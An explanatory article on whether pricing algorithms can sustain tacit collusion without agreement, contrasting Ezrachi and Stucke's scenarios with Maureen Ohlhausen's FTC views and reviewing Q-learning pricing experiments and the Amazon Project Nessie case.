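# Maureen Ohlhausen and the Ezrachi–Stucke thesis that pricing algorithms can collude without an agreement

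## Ezrachi and Stucke's case that algorithms can collude without an agreement

A pricing algorithm is software that sets a seller's prices automatically from data such as stock, demand and rivals' prices. In their 2016 book *Virtual Competition*, the law professors Ariel Ezrachi, of Oxford, and Maurice Stucke, of the University of Tennessee, argued that such algorithms could keep prices high without any agreement between sellers, and so beyond the reach of antitrust law. In May 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then Acting Chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called some of these concerns "a bit alarmist" and said existing law could deal with them.

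### Express and tacit collusion

In express collusion, rivals agree on prices or output, directly or through a go-between. This is the ordinary cartel, and it is illegal. In tacit collusion, which lawyers also call conscious parallelism, the sellers make no agreement. Each watches the others, recognises that a price cut would only provoke matching cuts, and keeps its price higher than it would be if they competed. Economists call this a supracompetitive price.

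Tacit collusion is older than computers. In *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* (2024), Ezrachi and Stucke give the example of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where a federal appeals court attributed high petrol prices to tacit collusion. The island had few stations, they sold the same product at prices everyone could see, and a driver who wanted cheaper fuel had to book and pay for a ferry to the mainland.

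Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. It does not cover a firm acting alone, even one that charges more because it expects its rivals to do the same. A plaintiff must therefore produce evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstances, but parallel prices are not enough without further evidence, such as an exchange of confidential information. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", and European law leaves the same gap. The reasoning is that a court cannot condemn a firm for responding sensibly to its market. Buyers may still pay as much as a cartel would have charged, which is why competition agencies try to block mergers that would make tacit collusion easier.

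### Why speed matters

Much of Ezrachi and Stucke's argument depends on how long a price-cutter can keep its advantage. Suppose two petrol stations each have costs of €1.00 a litre and sell 1,000 litres a day at €1.10, earning €100 a day. If one cuts its price to €1.09, it sells all 2,000 litres and earns €180 a day until the other matches the cut. After that, each sells 1,000 litres a day at €1.09 and earns €90.

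The station that cuts its price gains €80 a day until its rival matches the cut, then loses €10 a day. If matching takes a day, the station gains €80, which the later losses wipe out in eight days. If it takes three hours, the gain is €10 and is gone in one day. If it takes a minute, the gain is about six cents, and within ten minutes the station is worse off than if it had left its price alone.

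A patient station that cuts its price ends up worse off even if its rival takes a day to match, but an impatient one may gain. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), discuss this in terms of the discount factor, the weight δ that a firm puts on profit one period ahead compared with profit now. Collusion holds only if δ is high enough. For the two stations, with a period equal to the time the rival takes to match, the cut is profitable if 80 > 10δ/(1 − δ), or δ < 8/9. A station that is short of cash might discount profits that steeply over several months, but no business does so over a minute.

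Speed also makes it cheaper to lead prices upwards. If one station goes to €1.11 and the other follows a day later, the leader forgoes €100 of profit. Provided drivers buy as much as before, it then earns €110 a day instead of €100 and needs ten days to recover the loss. If the other follows within a minute, the leader forgoes about seven cents. Firms once announced increases weeks ahead and waited to see whether rivals would join them. Ezrachi and Stucke expect algorithms to complete the same exchange in seconds.

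### The four scenarios

In *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (*University of Illinois Law Review*, 2017), Ezrachi and Stucke distinguish four ways software might contribute to collusion.

In the first scenario, which Ezrachi and Stucke call the messenger, people agree to fix prices and use algorithms to carry out and police the agreement. David Topkins and his co-conspirators, who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, agreed on prices and then adopted algorithms to coordinate price changes. The US Department of Justice charged Topkins in 2015, and he pleaded guilty.

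In a hub and spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a common intermediary, such as a software vendor. Each seller's contract with the vendor may be an ordinary purchase, so it is difficult to tell when a set of such contracts amounts to a conspiracy among the sellers. Stucke pointed out to a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Maurice E. Stucke*, 2023) that the first hotel to hire a pricing vendor cannot be colluding with anyone, since no rival uses the vendor yet. The second and third may join only because the software works well. By the time nearly every hotel has joined, the vendor's price may in effect be the market price, but it is hard to say when the hotels broke the law, or which of them did.

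In the predictable agent scenario, rivals share no common vendor and have no contact with each other. People at each firm separately program an algorithm to follow rivals' price rises and punish their cuts, and they expect higher prices if the other firms do the same. An enforcer might still find evidence of motive. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement, but under a 1984 appeals court decision, the FTC would have to show an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any independent, legitimate business reason if there were no agreement. Most firms could offer such a reason, or at least say that they needed the algorithm to keep up with rivals that have faster software.

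In the digital eye scenario, the motive to collude is also absent. A firm gives a self-learning algorithm a goal, such as maximum profit, and even forbids it to fix prices illegally. The algorithm learns by trial and error that tacit collusion is the most profitable strategy. Its developers may have known that this could happen, but they did not seek it and could not have predicted when it would start or how long it would last.

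According to Ezrachi and Stucke, conduct that is illegal *per se* can be condemned without proof of harm, whereas under the rule of reason a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

| Scenario | Evidence of agreement | Use of evidence about intent | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Strong | Limited | Illegal *per se* |
| Hub and spoke | Mixed | Clarifies purpose and likely effect | *Per se* or rule of reason |
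| Predictable agent | None | Shows motive and awareness | Possible under Section 5 of the FTC Act or EU rules on dominant firms |
| Digital eye | None | None available | Unclear |

In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) say that the messenger and hub and spoke scenarios are widely accepted. They also answer economists who doubt that sellers can collude without communicating. The dispute concerns the predictable agent and the digital eye, and the digital eye is the more speculative of the two. A programmer could have written a rule to match every price cut long before 2017, when the digital eye was still a forecast. The OECD paper acknowledged that most of the strategies it discussed did not yet use advanced neural networks. Its nearest evidence was a Google DeepMind experiment in which two learning agents came to cooperate in a game that rewarded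 cooperation. Economists have since run experiments with algorithms that set prices.

### Where they expect it to happen

Ezrachi and Stucke write in the OECD paper that algorithmic tacit collusion "will not affect every (or even most) markets". They expect it where a few firms sell similar products at prices their rivals can see, and where those rivals can punish a discount quickly. Barriers must also keep new sellers out, and buyers must be too small to bargain for special terms, so that neither group can disrupt the collusion. Frequent, small sales make collusion easier too, because a large order can tempt a seller to undercut its rivals.

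One maxim from the experimental literature holds that tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three, and almost unknown with four or more. Ezrachi and Stucke doubt that the evidence for this is that clear, and they suggest that algorithms could extend tacit collusion to markets with five or six large firms. In his Senate testimony, Stucke raised the figure to eight.

The petrol example shows why speed might have this effect. With six stations instead of two, a station that cuts its price and captures the whole market sells 6,000 litres and earns €540 a day, €440 more than its usual €100. If the others take a day to match, the lower price takes 44 days to cancel that gain, so the temptation to cut is far greater than with two stations. If they take a minute, the gain is only about 31 cents. Faster matching can therefore offset the larger gain from cutting when there are more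 sellers. However, the arithmetic assumes that all five rivals notice the cut and match it, and that the six stations were already charging the high price. Speed alone does not explain how they could reach that price without talking.

### The petrol studies

The OECD paper's evidence from real markets came mainly from three studies of petrol prices, all in places where a government had made prices easier to see.

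From February 2012, Chile required gas stations to post their prices on a government website and keep them up to date. The economist Fernando Luco found that margins rose by 10% on average. They rose most in low-income areas, where few drivers compared prices, and rose least or sometimes fell where many drivers did, mainly in high-income areas.

Germany's government suspected that five companies, which together had about 65% of fuel sales, dominated the market away from the motorways. Station owners drove past their competitors several times a day to note prices. When Aral began a round of increases, Shell followed exactly three hours later in 90% of cases. To promote competition, the government then required stations to report every price change in real time and passed the data on to consumers. Ralf Dewenter, Ulrich Heimeshoff and Hendrik Lüth found that petrol prices rose by about 1.2 to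 3.3 euro cents relative to a control group, and diesel by about 2 cents.

In Perth, Australia, four oil companies and two supermarket chains dominated the market. From 2001, a scheme called Fuelwatch required each to submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m. and hold them for 24 hours. Rivals could see those prices online the same afternoon. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that BP, the market leader, taught the others a pricing pattern by experiment, and that a stable pattern took 12 years to form. After 2010, BP began to raise prices on Thursdays, at first at most of its own stations. Within two years the Thursday rise had become the reference point for the whole market, and margins improved substantially.

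These studies show the effect of price transparency, not of algorithms. Ezrachi and Stucke infer that if publishing prices helped human sellers coordinate, software that reads the same prices and reacts within milliseconds should help them more. This is plausible, but the Chilean result indicates that transparency also helps buyers and can push margins down where enough of them shop around. Ezrachi and Stucke accept that a petrol-price app may well promote competition in a market with many sellers and well-informed drivers.

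The paper's most direct evidence about pricing software came from a2i Systems, a Danish company that sells it to petrol stations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a test in which stations using the software averaged 5% higher margins than a control group. One client, a chain with about 700 stations and a quarter of the Danish market, had wanted to avoid price wars or reduce their cost. But higher margins need not mean weaker competition. The company's chief executive described the method as "making margin on people who don't care", which sounds more like charging inattentive customers extra than coordinating with competitors.

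### What they proposed to do about it

Since prosecution would usually fail, Ezrachi and Stucke looked for ways to make tacit collusion unstable. Their central proposal was an "algorithmic tacit collusion incubator", a simulation run by a competition agency. The agency would examine the pricing algorithms available in a market and run its own alongside them until the simulation reproduced the industry's responses. It could then change conditions, such as by adding a new entrant or slowing price changes, and see whether prices stayed high. They conceded that such a model would be fairly static, while the algorithms in the market kept changing.

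Ezrachi and Stucke proposed testing a forced delay on price changes. If sellers could change prices only once a day, a discounter would have time to win customers before its rivals responded. A variant would allow immediate cuts but delay increases. Ezrachi and Stucke warned that a large rival could then undercut the discounter, which would be unable to quickly raise its price again, and that fear of this might deter discounts altogether. Their own evidence raises a more basic doubt about whether delays prevent coordination. They cite Western Australia as already limiting petrol stations to one price change a day, but sellers in Perth learned to coordinate under that rule.

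They also considered hiding prices from rivals while showing them to buyers. A driver's app could announce that the car needs fuel, and nearby stations could reply with private quotes. Rivals would then find discounts hard to detect and so hard to punish. But a station with enough personal data could also quote each driver the most they are likely to pay.

Ezrachi and Stucke also made a more conventional suggestion, stronger merger control. Agencies could look harder at deals that remove a disruptive seller, including one that is likely to discount because it needs cash (a low δ). But merger control does nothing when the switch to algorithms itself softens competition. Ezrachi and Stucke were doubtful about audits, because a learning algorithm may have changed since the regulator examined it and a neural network may be too opaque to examine. They did not claim that any of these measures would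 solve the problem.

### Markets with several pricing vendors

In their 2024 article, Ezrachi and Stucke extend the argument to markets where sellers buy their pricing from several competing vendors. They argue that the vendors' algorithms could learn to collude tacitly with one another instead of helping their clients undercut other vendors' clients. They call this secondary algorithmic tacit collusion.

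Ezrachi and Stucke imagine four vendors that set prices for 100,000 petrol stations in the north-eastern United States, 25,000 each. Tacit collusion would ordinarily break down among so many stations, but four vendors can keep track of one another. If one recommends discounts in some places, the other three can undercut its clients there and keep prices high elsewhere. Vendors may also signal their intentions publicly through marketing that promises clients an end to price wars. Having many sellers would then protect buyers much less than it appears to, because competition would depend on the number of vendors.

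Ezrachi and Stucke cite in support a 2021 working paper by the economists Marcel Wieting and Geza Sapi on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, where sellers used at least six pricing services. For products with three to five sellers, the most prominently displayed price rose by less than 0.5% on average when one seller used such a service, but by 4% when two did. With six to eight sellers, the price rose by 0.78% when two did, and with nine or more it fell significantly. The price also fell by 13% when a product's only seller used an algorithm. The pattern fits softer competition among small groups of sellers, but it does not show that the pricing services were responding to one another. The study they also cite of algorithm adoption by German petrol stations does not show this either, since it did not focus on which station used which service.

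Section 1 would be no more useful against vendors that colluded in this way than against sellers that did. Ezrachi and Stucke therefore turn to Section 5 of the FTC Act, market investigations, and closer review of mergers between vendors. They argue that such mergers are easy to overlook because agencies tend to ask a company's customers whether a deal will hurt them. A pricing vendor's customers are the sellers, who would profit from higher prices and so have no reason to complain. They also consider a ban on outsourcing prices to vendors, but make it depend on whether the practice generally harms competition. They leave that question open, partly because of the price falls on Bol.com.

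## Ohlhausen's answer in 2017 and her second look in 2024

In a speech on 23 May 2017, *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, Ohlhausen argued that antitrust law could already deal with pricing algorithms. She expected that the agencies would have to change how they investigate, as they had when firms moved from paper to email, but she saw no need for new rules. She cited *Virtual Competition* once, in a footnote to her remark that "voices have been raised in alarm", and did not go through its four scenarios, so her examples match them only roughly.

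### The owner with the ladder

Ohlhausen's main example involves no computers, only three petrol stations at the sole stoplight in a small desert town in 1970. They sell the only fuel within 150 miles and have charged the same price for years. Then one owner starts raising the price on his sign by five cents a gallon at 6 a.m. every Monday and putting the old price back at 10 a.m. He never discusses this with the other owners.

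He is in effect inviting his rivals to follow. If his station earns €100 a day, like those in the earlier example, four hours without customers cost him about €17. Ohlhausen said that he breaks no law. The other owners don't break the law either if each decides to follow him, even if all three then keep the higher price.

Ohlhausen said the law leaves the owners alone because "there is no sensible remedy here". A court would have to order each owner to ignore a sign he can see across the street, and it would end up regulating prices, which is the opposite of what antitrust law is for. Her argument does not depend on tacit collusion being harmless. She quoted a 1992 opinion in which an appeals court called such pricing undesirable but asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

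Instead, Ohlhausen said, the agencies rely mainly on merger control. That would not help the drivers in her town, because an agency could stop two of the three stations from merging but could not add a fourth.

Ohlhausen also thought that tacit collusion "frequently fails or breaks down in the real world". Her town has the features that Ezrachi and Stucke also look for, such as identical fuel and prices that everyone can see. She said the arrangement would generally collapse if any one of these features were missing. For example, a station that could discount secretly would have a strong incentive to do so.

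Ezrachi and Stucke disagree with her about how much software changes these conditions. An algorithm can read every price a rival posts online, which leaves less room for secret discounts, but it cannot make different products identical. Ohlhausen agreed that markets can become much more transparent as they move online, and that this can help or hurt consumers. She did not estimate how much more often tacit collusion would succeed as a result.

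### The binoculars

Ohlhausen called a single firm's use of an algorithm "the easiest question". She compared it to a station owner who buys binoculars to read his competitors' signs from his office. She conceded that the binoculars make tacit coordination easier and that an agency might consider that when reviewing a later merger. But she said the agency would not ban binoculars, because firms need to understand their markets to compete.

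This is the closest she came to the predictable agent scenario, in which each firm separately programs its software to follow rivals' prices. The comparison covers only half of what such software does. An owner with binoculars sees a discount sooner, but he still has to fetch the ladder to change his sign. Pricing software also changes the price, and the speed of the whole response makes a discount unprofitable. Ohlhausen's legal point still holds, since a fast response is no more an agreement than a slow one, but the comparison is a poor guide to how much the software might change the market.

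She also left out Section 5 of the FTC Act, the one federal law that might apply to the predictable agent, although she led the agency that enforces it.

### Signals, airlines and Bob

Ohlhausen then turned to a variant of the messenger scenario, in which competitors use algorithms to communicate. Executives might program their software to send signals that only rivals' software could detect, and so agree on prices out of the authorities' sight. She said it made no legal difference whether competitors communicated by phone, algorithm or Morse code.

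Her precedent was a case against a group of airlines that had used a shared fare system to signal to one another. According to a US government note for the OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) roundtable, six airlines jointly owned the system, which published fares to the public but also let the airlines hold what were essentially private conversations about them. The case is good evidence that enforcers could recognise signalling by computer, but the Justice Department settled it in 1994, so no court had to decide after a trial whether the signals amounted to an agreement.

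The note also explains how the poster sellers on Amazon carried out their conspiracy. One seller's software found the lowest price offered by anyone outside the conspiracy and set a price just below it. Another seller's software matched that price. After that, the scheme needed little human involvement beyond spot checks.

Ohlhausen accepted that such agreements might be hard to detect, but said the same was true of any cartel whose members know they are breaking the law. The Justice Department deals with this by offering leniency to conspirators who come forward early. She pointed to about $11 billion in criminal fines since 1997 and an average prison sentence of 22 months in recent years. These figures show that the department catches cartels, but not what share. Leniency works only if somebody knows about a conspiracy and can confess to it.

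Ohlhausen's last example is a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Competitors hand their pricing to the same outside vendor, each tells the vendor its confidential strategy, and the vendor programs its algorithm to maximise prices across the industry. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

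The Bob test works well to stop a firm from escaping liability by having software do what an employee could not lawfully do. But Ohlhausen's conclusion also relied on the converse, that an algorithm may do whatever Bob may do. She said that using algorithms in ways that "do not offend traditional antitrust norms" was unlikely to create new kinds of liability. Ezrachi and Stucke are concerned with conduct that has always been lawful for Bob, but that did limited damage because he was slow and could watch only so many prices.

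Ohlhausen ended by saying that she was "not yet afraid of the things that go beep in the night".

### The missing scenario

Ohlhausen said nothing specific about the digital eye, in which self-learning algorithms arrive at tacit collusion that nobody intended. She mentioned only that some algorithms become more accurate over time by finding patterns in data. Her argument implies that sellers would not be liable if their algorithms learned to keep prices high by watching each other, because the algorithms would have made no agreement and people may lawfully do the same. The leniency programme would not help, because nobody would have anything to confess, so merger control would be the remaining tool. But she did not draw these conclusions herself, and she called some concerns about algorithms "a bit alarmist" without singling out this one.

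The US note to the OECD, dated three days after her speech, is more explicit. Her agency and the Justice Department submitted it jointly, so it is not a statement of her own views. In its first footnote, the agencies assume that people write the pricing algorithm. They say that scenarios in which artificial intelligence makes decisions outside its programming "seem too speculative to consider at this time".

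The agencies partly agreed with Ezrachi and Stucke about algorithms that people do write. They acknowledged that rapid automated pricing probably reduces what a firm gains from discounting, whether or not the firm belongs to a cartel. They also said that if several firms unknowingly bought the same software, their prices might align without any agreement, and that this was unlikely to be illegal. Like Ohlhausen, the agencies relied on merger control, partly because an adequate remedy was so hard to design. But they excluded the effect of widespread pricing algorithms on merger analysis from the note, so they did not explain how their main safeguard would need to change.

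Terrell McSweeny, another FTC commissioner, had taken the digital eye more seriously the day before Ohlhausen spoke. In *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, a speech at Ezrachi's university, Oxford, McSweeny (2017) discussed the collusion scenarios in *Virtual Competition* and raised the possibility that independent algorithms might "gravitate collectively towards higher prices on their own". She described a model by the economist Bruno Salcedo in which firms can "decode" one another's algorithms and prices can come close to monopoly levels. When the firms in the model could hide their algorithms, they chose not to.

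McSweeny called the concern "largely theoretical" but "not fanciful". She gave a reason for it to matter that Ohlhausen's speech doesn't include. In many markets, she said, consumers benefit when firms fail to keep prices high together, and antitrust law is meant to encourage that failure. Software that helped firms keep prices high together without an illegal agreement would benefit them and harm their customers.

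The two commissioners were closer on policy than this suggests. McSweeny wanted research into whether increasingly autonomous software tends to collude without being programmed to, and tougher merger review if such software made coordination easier. She did not want to outlaw pricing algorithms or tacit collusion. Ohlhausen's September 2017 speech, *Antitrust Enforcement in the Digital Age*, did not discuss algorithmic collusion but shows how she approached such uncertainty. She said that regulators "possess no crystal ball" and that people who want to restructure markets should first produce evidence that the markets are failing. She also said that antitrust should evolve as enforcers get better at predicting harm.

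### Ezrachi and Stucke's reply

Ohlhausen's strongest argument is about remedies. Even if algorithms make tacit collusion more common, it would be difficult to tell a seller to set its prices as if its rivals did not exist, and an order to stop matching rivals' prices would also stop it from matching their discounts. Ezrachi and Stucke largely concede this in their 2020 article. They write that condemning firms for reacting rationally to their market would itself distort competition, and that the same may be true when bots react for them.

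The article does not name Ohlhausen, although it cites McSweeny's speech and the US note. Ezrachi and Stucke were answering sceptics such as the economists Ulrich Schwalbe, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis, who doubt that more than two sellers can collude for long without communicating. Ohlhausen was less sceptical, since the three owners in her example collude without communicating. But their reply is relevant to her claim that tacit collusion frequently breaks down.

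Ezrachi and Stucke point out that judges already accept that businesses can sustain tacit collusion without communicating. In 1969 Richard Posner, later a federal appeals judge, wrote that prices were unlikely to stay above cost for long without some explicit communication. In 2015 he decided a case about text message prices, which had risen while costs fell. The plaintiffs had an email in which a T-Mobile executive called his company's latest increase "colusive". Posner took this to mean tacit collusion, which was lawful, and the plaintiffs lost. He accepted that each company could have decided independently that it would be better off charging more.

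Ezrachi and Stucke argue that if the sceptics were right, the law should be much harsher. Courts could treat parallel high prices among three or more sellers as proof that the sellers had talked, and could then easily find an illegal agreement. Courts do not do this, which Ezrachi and Stucke take as a sign that tacit collusion happens fairly often. They also doubt that the results of laboratory experiments lasting a few hours apply well to firms that have watched each other for years.

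This is a stronger objection to the claim that silent collusion is impossible than to Ohlhausen's claim that it is fragile. A court that refuses to infer an agreement from parallel prices finds only that the prices have another plausible explanation. Judges may also be cautious because they might punish innocent firms. The rule is therefore weak evidence of how often sellers manage to keep prices high.

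In the second part of the reply, Ezrachi and Stucke argue that if self-learning software could not learn to collude, firms that already benefited from high prices would not let it start a price war. Firms would instead train it to avoid one, program it with a strategy that people had devised, or not use it. Ezrachi and Stucke had found no vendor that advertised software that could start and win a price war. One vendor, Boomerang, promised to "put an end to price wars before they even begin".

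On this view, the concern does not depend on the digital eye, because firms can use the simpler programs of the predictable agent scenario if learning algorithms fail to collude. But the argument applies best to markets where prices are already high. Elsewhere, each seller chooses software for its own benefit, and a newcomer with low costs might want a program that undercuts everyone. A vendor's advertisement also does not show what its software does to prices.

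### What about Bob?

Ohlhausen left the FTC in 2018 and is now a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She and two colleagues at the firm reconsidered her test in a book chapter, *What About Bob?* (Ohlhausen, Owings and Allen 2024). They discuss at length the RealPage litigation, in which tenants allege that landlords fixed rents through shared software. They disclose in a footnote that their firm represents a defendant in the litigation, and say that the chapter expresses their own views.

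Ohlhausen and her colleagues judged the Bob test "still apt" and advised businesses to consider three risk factors. One is how much discretion the software's users keep. Sellers who agree to be bound by an algorithm's prices, as David Topkins and his fellow poster sellers did, are fixing prices in the ordinary way. Recommendations are a harder case. The Justice Department and the FTC had argued in court filings that competitors could break the law by jointly delegating even the starting point of their prices, whether or not they later departed from it. Ohlhausen and her colleagues preferred the approach of the first courts to rule in the RealPage case and in *Gibson*, a case about Las Vegas hotels. Those courts required more than a recommendation that users could ignore. Ohlhausen and her colleagues compared the software's output to a manufacturer's suggested retail price, which dealers may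 lawfully adopt if nobody coerces them, but recognised that the cases on suggested prices concern a supplier and its dealers rather than a group of competitors.

Another factor is whether the algorithm uses confidential data. Bob may not pass one competitor's secrets to another, but it is less clear what counts as passing them on through software. A vendor might combine its clients' data only to learn that demand is weakening, then advise each client without using anything about the others' prices. The risk is highest when the software combines competitors' confidential data to forecast supply and uses the forecast to advise each of them. In *Gibson*, the judge was persuaded by a comparison between the software and a lawyer who gets better with every client but keeps each one's secrets. This comparison is another form of the Bob test and has the same weakness, because no lawyer sets prices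 every day for most of the hotels in a city.

The remaining factor, whether the algorithm can manipulate market conditions on its own and learn from the results, covers the digital eye. Ohlhausen and colleagues cite a 2023 OECD paper, according to which self-learning algorithms could "decide to collude" without sharing information, but there is no conclusive evidence that this is a significant problem. They call it "an area to watch" and note that no court has yet ruled on it. They do not say how the Bob test would apply, or what a firm should do if it discovered that its software had learned to collude.

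Their conclusion nevertheless goes beyond the 2017 speech. They repeat the original test, telling businesses to check whether a pricing tool does something a human would not be allowed to do. They add that a tool might also attract scrutiny because it does something no human could do with any amount of time and diligence. This is advice about legal risk, not a proposal to change the law, but it qualifies Ohlhausen's 2017 reassurance to firms that lawful conduct would generally stay lawful when software took it over.

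### Project Nessie

The qualification stems partly from a case that the FTC brought against Amazon in 2023. The FTC alleges that Amazon built an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to track other online retailers' prices and predict which of them would follow if Amazon charged more for a given product, so that Amazon could raise those prices with little risk of being undercut. David Shepardson of Reuters reported the FTC's allegation that the algorithm cost US households more than $1 billion. Amazon responded to the lawsuit as a whole by saying that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct.

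If the allegation is true, Amazon was in much the same position as the owner with the ladder, except that it could tell in advance when its rivals would follow. It needed no agreement with them and no confidential data. The FTC therefore brought this claim under the FTC Act instead of Section 1, calling Project Nessie an unfair method of competition. Ohlhausen had left the FTC Act out of her speech.

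Ohlhausen and colleagues acknowledge that the Bob test "may reach its limit" here. Bob has always been free to react to public prices, but he could not watch and respond as often as the FTC says Amazon's software did. They still defend the practice, writing that comparing prices and reacting to them is essential to competition and that antitrust law has never kept firms from using technology to do it better. They also say that pricing tools help firms capture more of what customers are willing to pay and put firms that use them on an equal footing. But an equal footing is not always good for buyers if it lets every seller match a discount at once.

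The court has not settled the question. In March 2025 Law360 reported that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had lost their state-law claims over the project for good. The FTC's case is due to go to trial in Seattle, without a jury, on 29 March 2027. On 30 November, after both sides had filed their final pretrial answers, Rhodes (2026) still gave that date in *Price Fixing*. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep it because a California judge called the January start of a separate trial against Amazon unrealistic.

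Ohlhausen appears to have published nothing on algorithmic collusion since the 2024 chapter. Wilson Sonsini's list of her selected publications and talks, which runs to mid-2026, includes nothing later on the subject, though it does include a co-written alert on New York's disclosure rules for personalised prices. In January 2026 the firm issued an unsigned review of algorithmic pricing law, in which it said that it still represented a defendant in the RealPage litigation. The firm expected courts and agencies to face, among other questions, how far AI models can now produce useful price recommendations from public, historical or aggregated data, which lawyers had previously considered less risky.

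## Experiments on whether learning algorithms keep prices high

In 2017, the US agencies set aside scenarios like the digital eye as "too speculative". Economists have since used simulated markets to test whether self-learning algorithms keep prices high. At first they mostly used a method called Q-learning.

### How Q-learning sets a price

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, or state. Suppose a seller has one rival and each can charge any of 15 prices. If the state is the pair of prices they charged last period, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The seller's software keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price it could charge next, or 3,375 cells in all. Each cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges price a in state s and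 chooses well afterwards.

Every period, the software finds the row for last period's prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes it picks one at random, to gather information about prices it has neglected. It then updates the one cell it used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, and s′ is the new state, made up of the prices both sellers have just charged. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′, where a′ is any price the seller could charge next. The discount factor δ is the same as in the petrol example. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much new evidence changes the old estimate.

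Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The seller earns 0.32, and the best estimate in the next row is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.21, so the cell becomes 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.21 = 6.03.

Because the state includes the rival's last price, the software can learn to respond differently to a rival that has just cut its price, even though nothing in the formula refers to collusion.

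### The simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested learning algorithms in a simulated market with two sellers. The products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller won most but not all customers. Each unit cost 1 to supply. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. The algorithms had no information about demand and could communicate only through their prices.

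The two algorithms began by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often. A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, reaching that point took 850,000 periods on average.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

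The profit gain is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. In this market, for every 100 potential customers, each seller would earn 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly pricing. If each earns 32.03, the profit gain is (32.03 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 9.74 / 11.46, or 85%.

That was the average for two sellers. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, so the old maxim that tacit collusion is almost unknown with four or more sellers did not hold for these algorithms.

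The profit gain fell sharply when collusion made no sense. It was 16% when Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that the algorithms gave little weight to future profits. It was also small when the algorithms had no record of past prices and so could not respond to a rival's price cut. Up to 12 percentage points of these gains could come from rounding, since the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available.

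### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Pricing software will also keep prices high if it has never learned how much it could earn by undercutting its rival, at least until its owner notices and replaces it. Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether their algorithms kept prices high for this reason or because the rival would punish a price cut.

They let two trained algorithms settle, then forced one of them to charge, for a single period, whatever price would earn it the most immediately. The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm forced to cut its price made less profit than if it had left the price alone.

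The two petrol stations had the same reason not to undercut each other. The return to high prices also matters, because the algorithms were constantly trying random prices during training and could not have kept prices high for long if every cut had led to a permanent price war. Calvano and colleagues also found that after a small forced cut, both algorithms set prices below the reduced price. They argued that a punishment would do this but a mechanical drift back to the old price would not.

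After this experiment, it was hard to dismiss the digital eye as too speculative. The agencies had imagined algorithms going outside their programming, but these algorithms did what they were programmed to do, which was to find profitable prices. The simulated market, however, was much simpler than a real one. In *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*, Florian Dorner argued that such simulations leave out many of the problems that learning software faces in practice, and that it was probably too early to change antitrust law because of them.

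### The time it takes to learn

If prices change once an hour, 850,000 periods last 97 years. Even if prices change every five minutes, that many periods last eight years, and the seller loses money on random prices during that time.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits start to rise long before training ends and that firms could train their software in a simulation first. To test this, they paired algorithms that had trained with different partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still take years if prices changed hourly.

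*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much sooner than Q-learning in the same kind of market, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. The Q-learning studies therefore showed that the digital eye was possible, but gave competition agencies little reason to expect it soon.

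### Punishment or poor exploration

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that prices may stay high because the algorithms stop exploring too soon, as did Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel separately. Den Boer and his co-authors showed that a forced price cut can produce the same price war and recovery even when the algorithms have not learned to punish deviations. They concluded that a proper test would have to try every possible deviation, not just one.

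Calvano and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Across the settings they tried, the profit gain tended to be largest when the algorithms explored a lot. In about half of the sessions with their main settings, each algorithm was already making the best response to the other. On average, the algorithms earned only 0.2% less profit than they could have. The researchers concluded that there was little scope to exploit a trained algorithm, "no matter how smart the opponent is".

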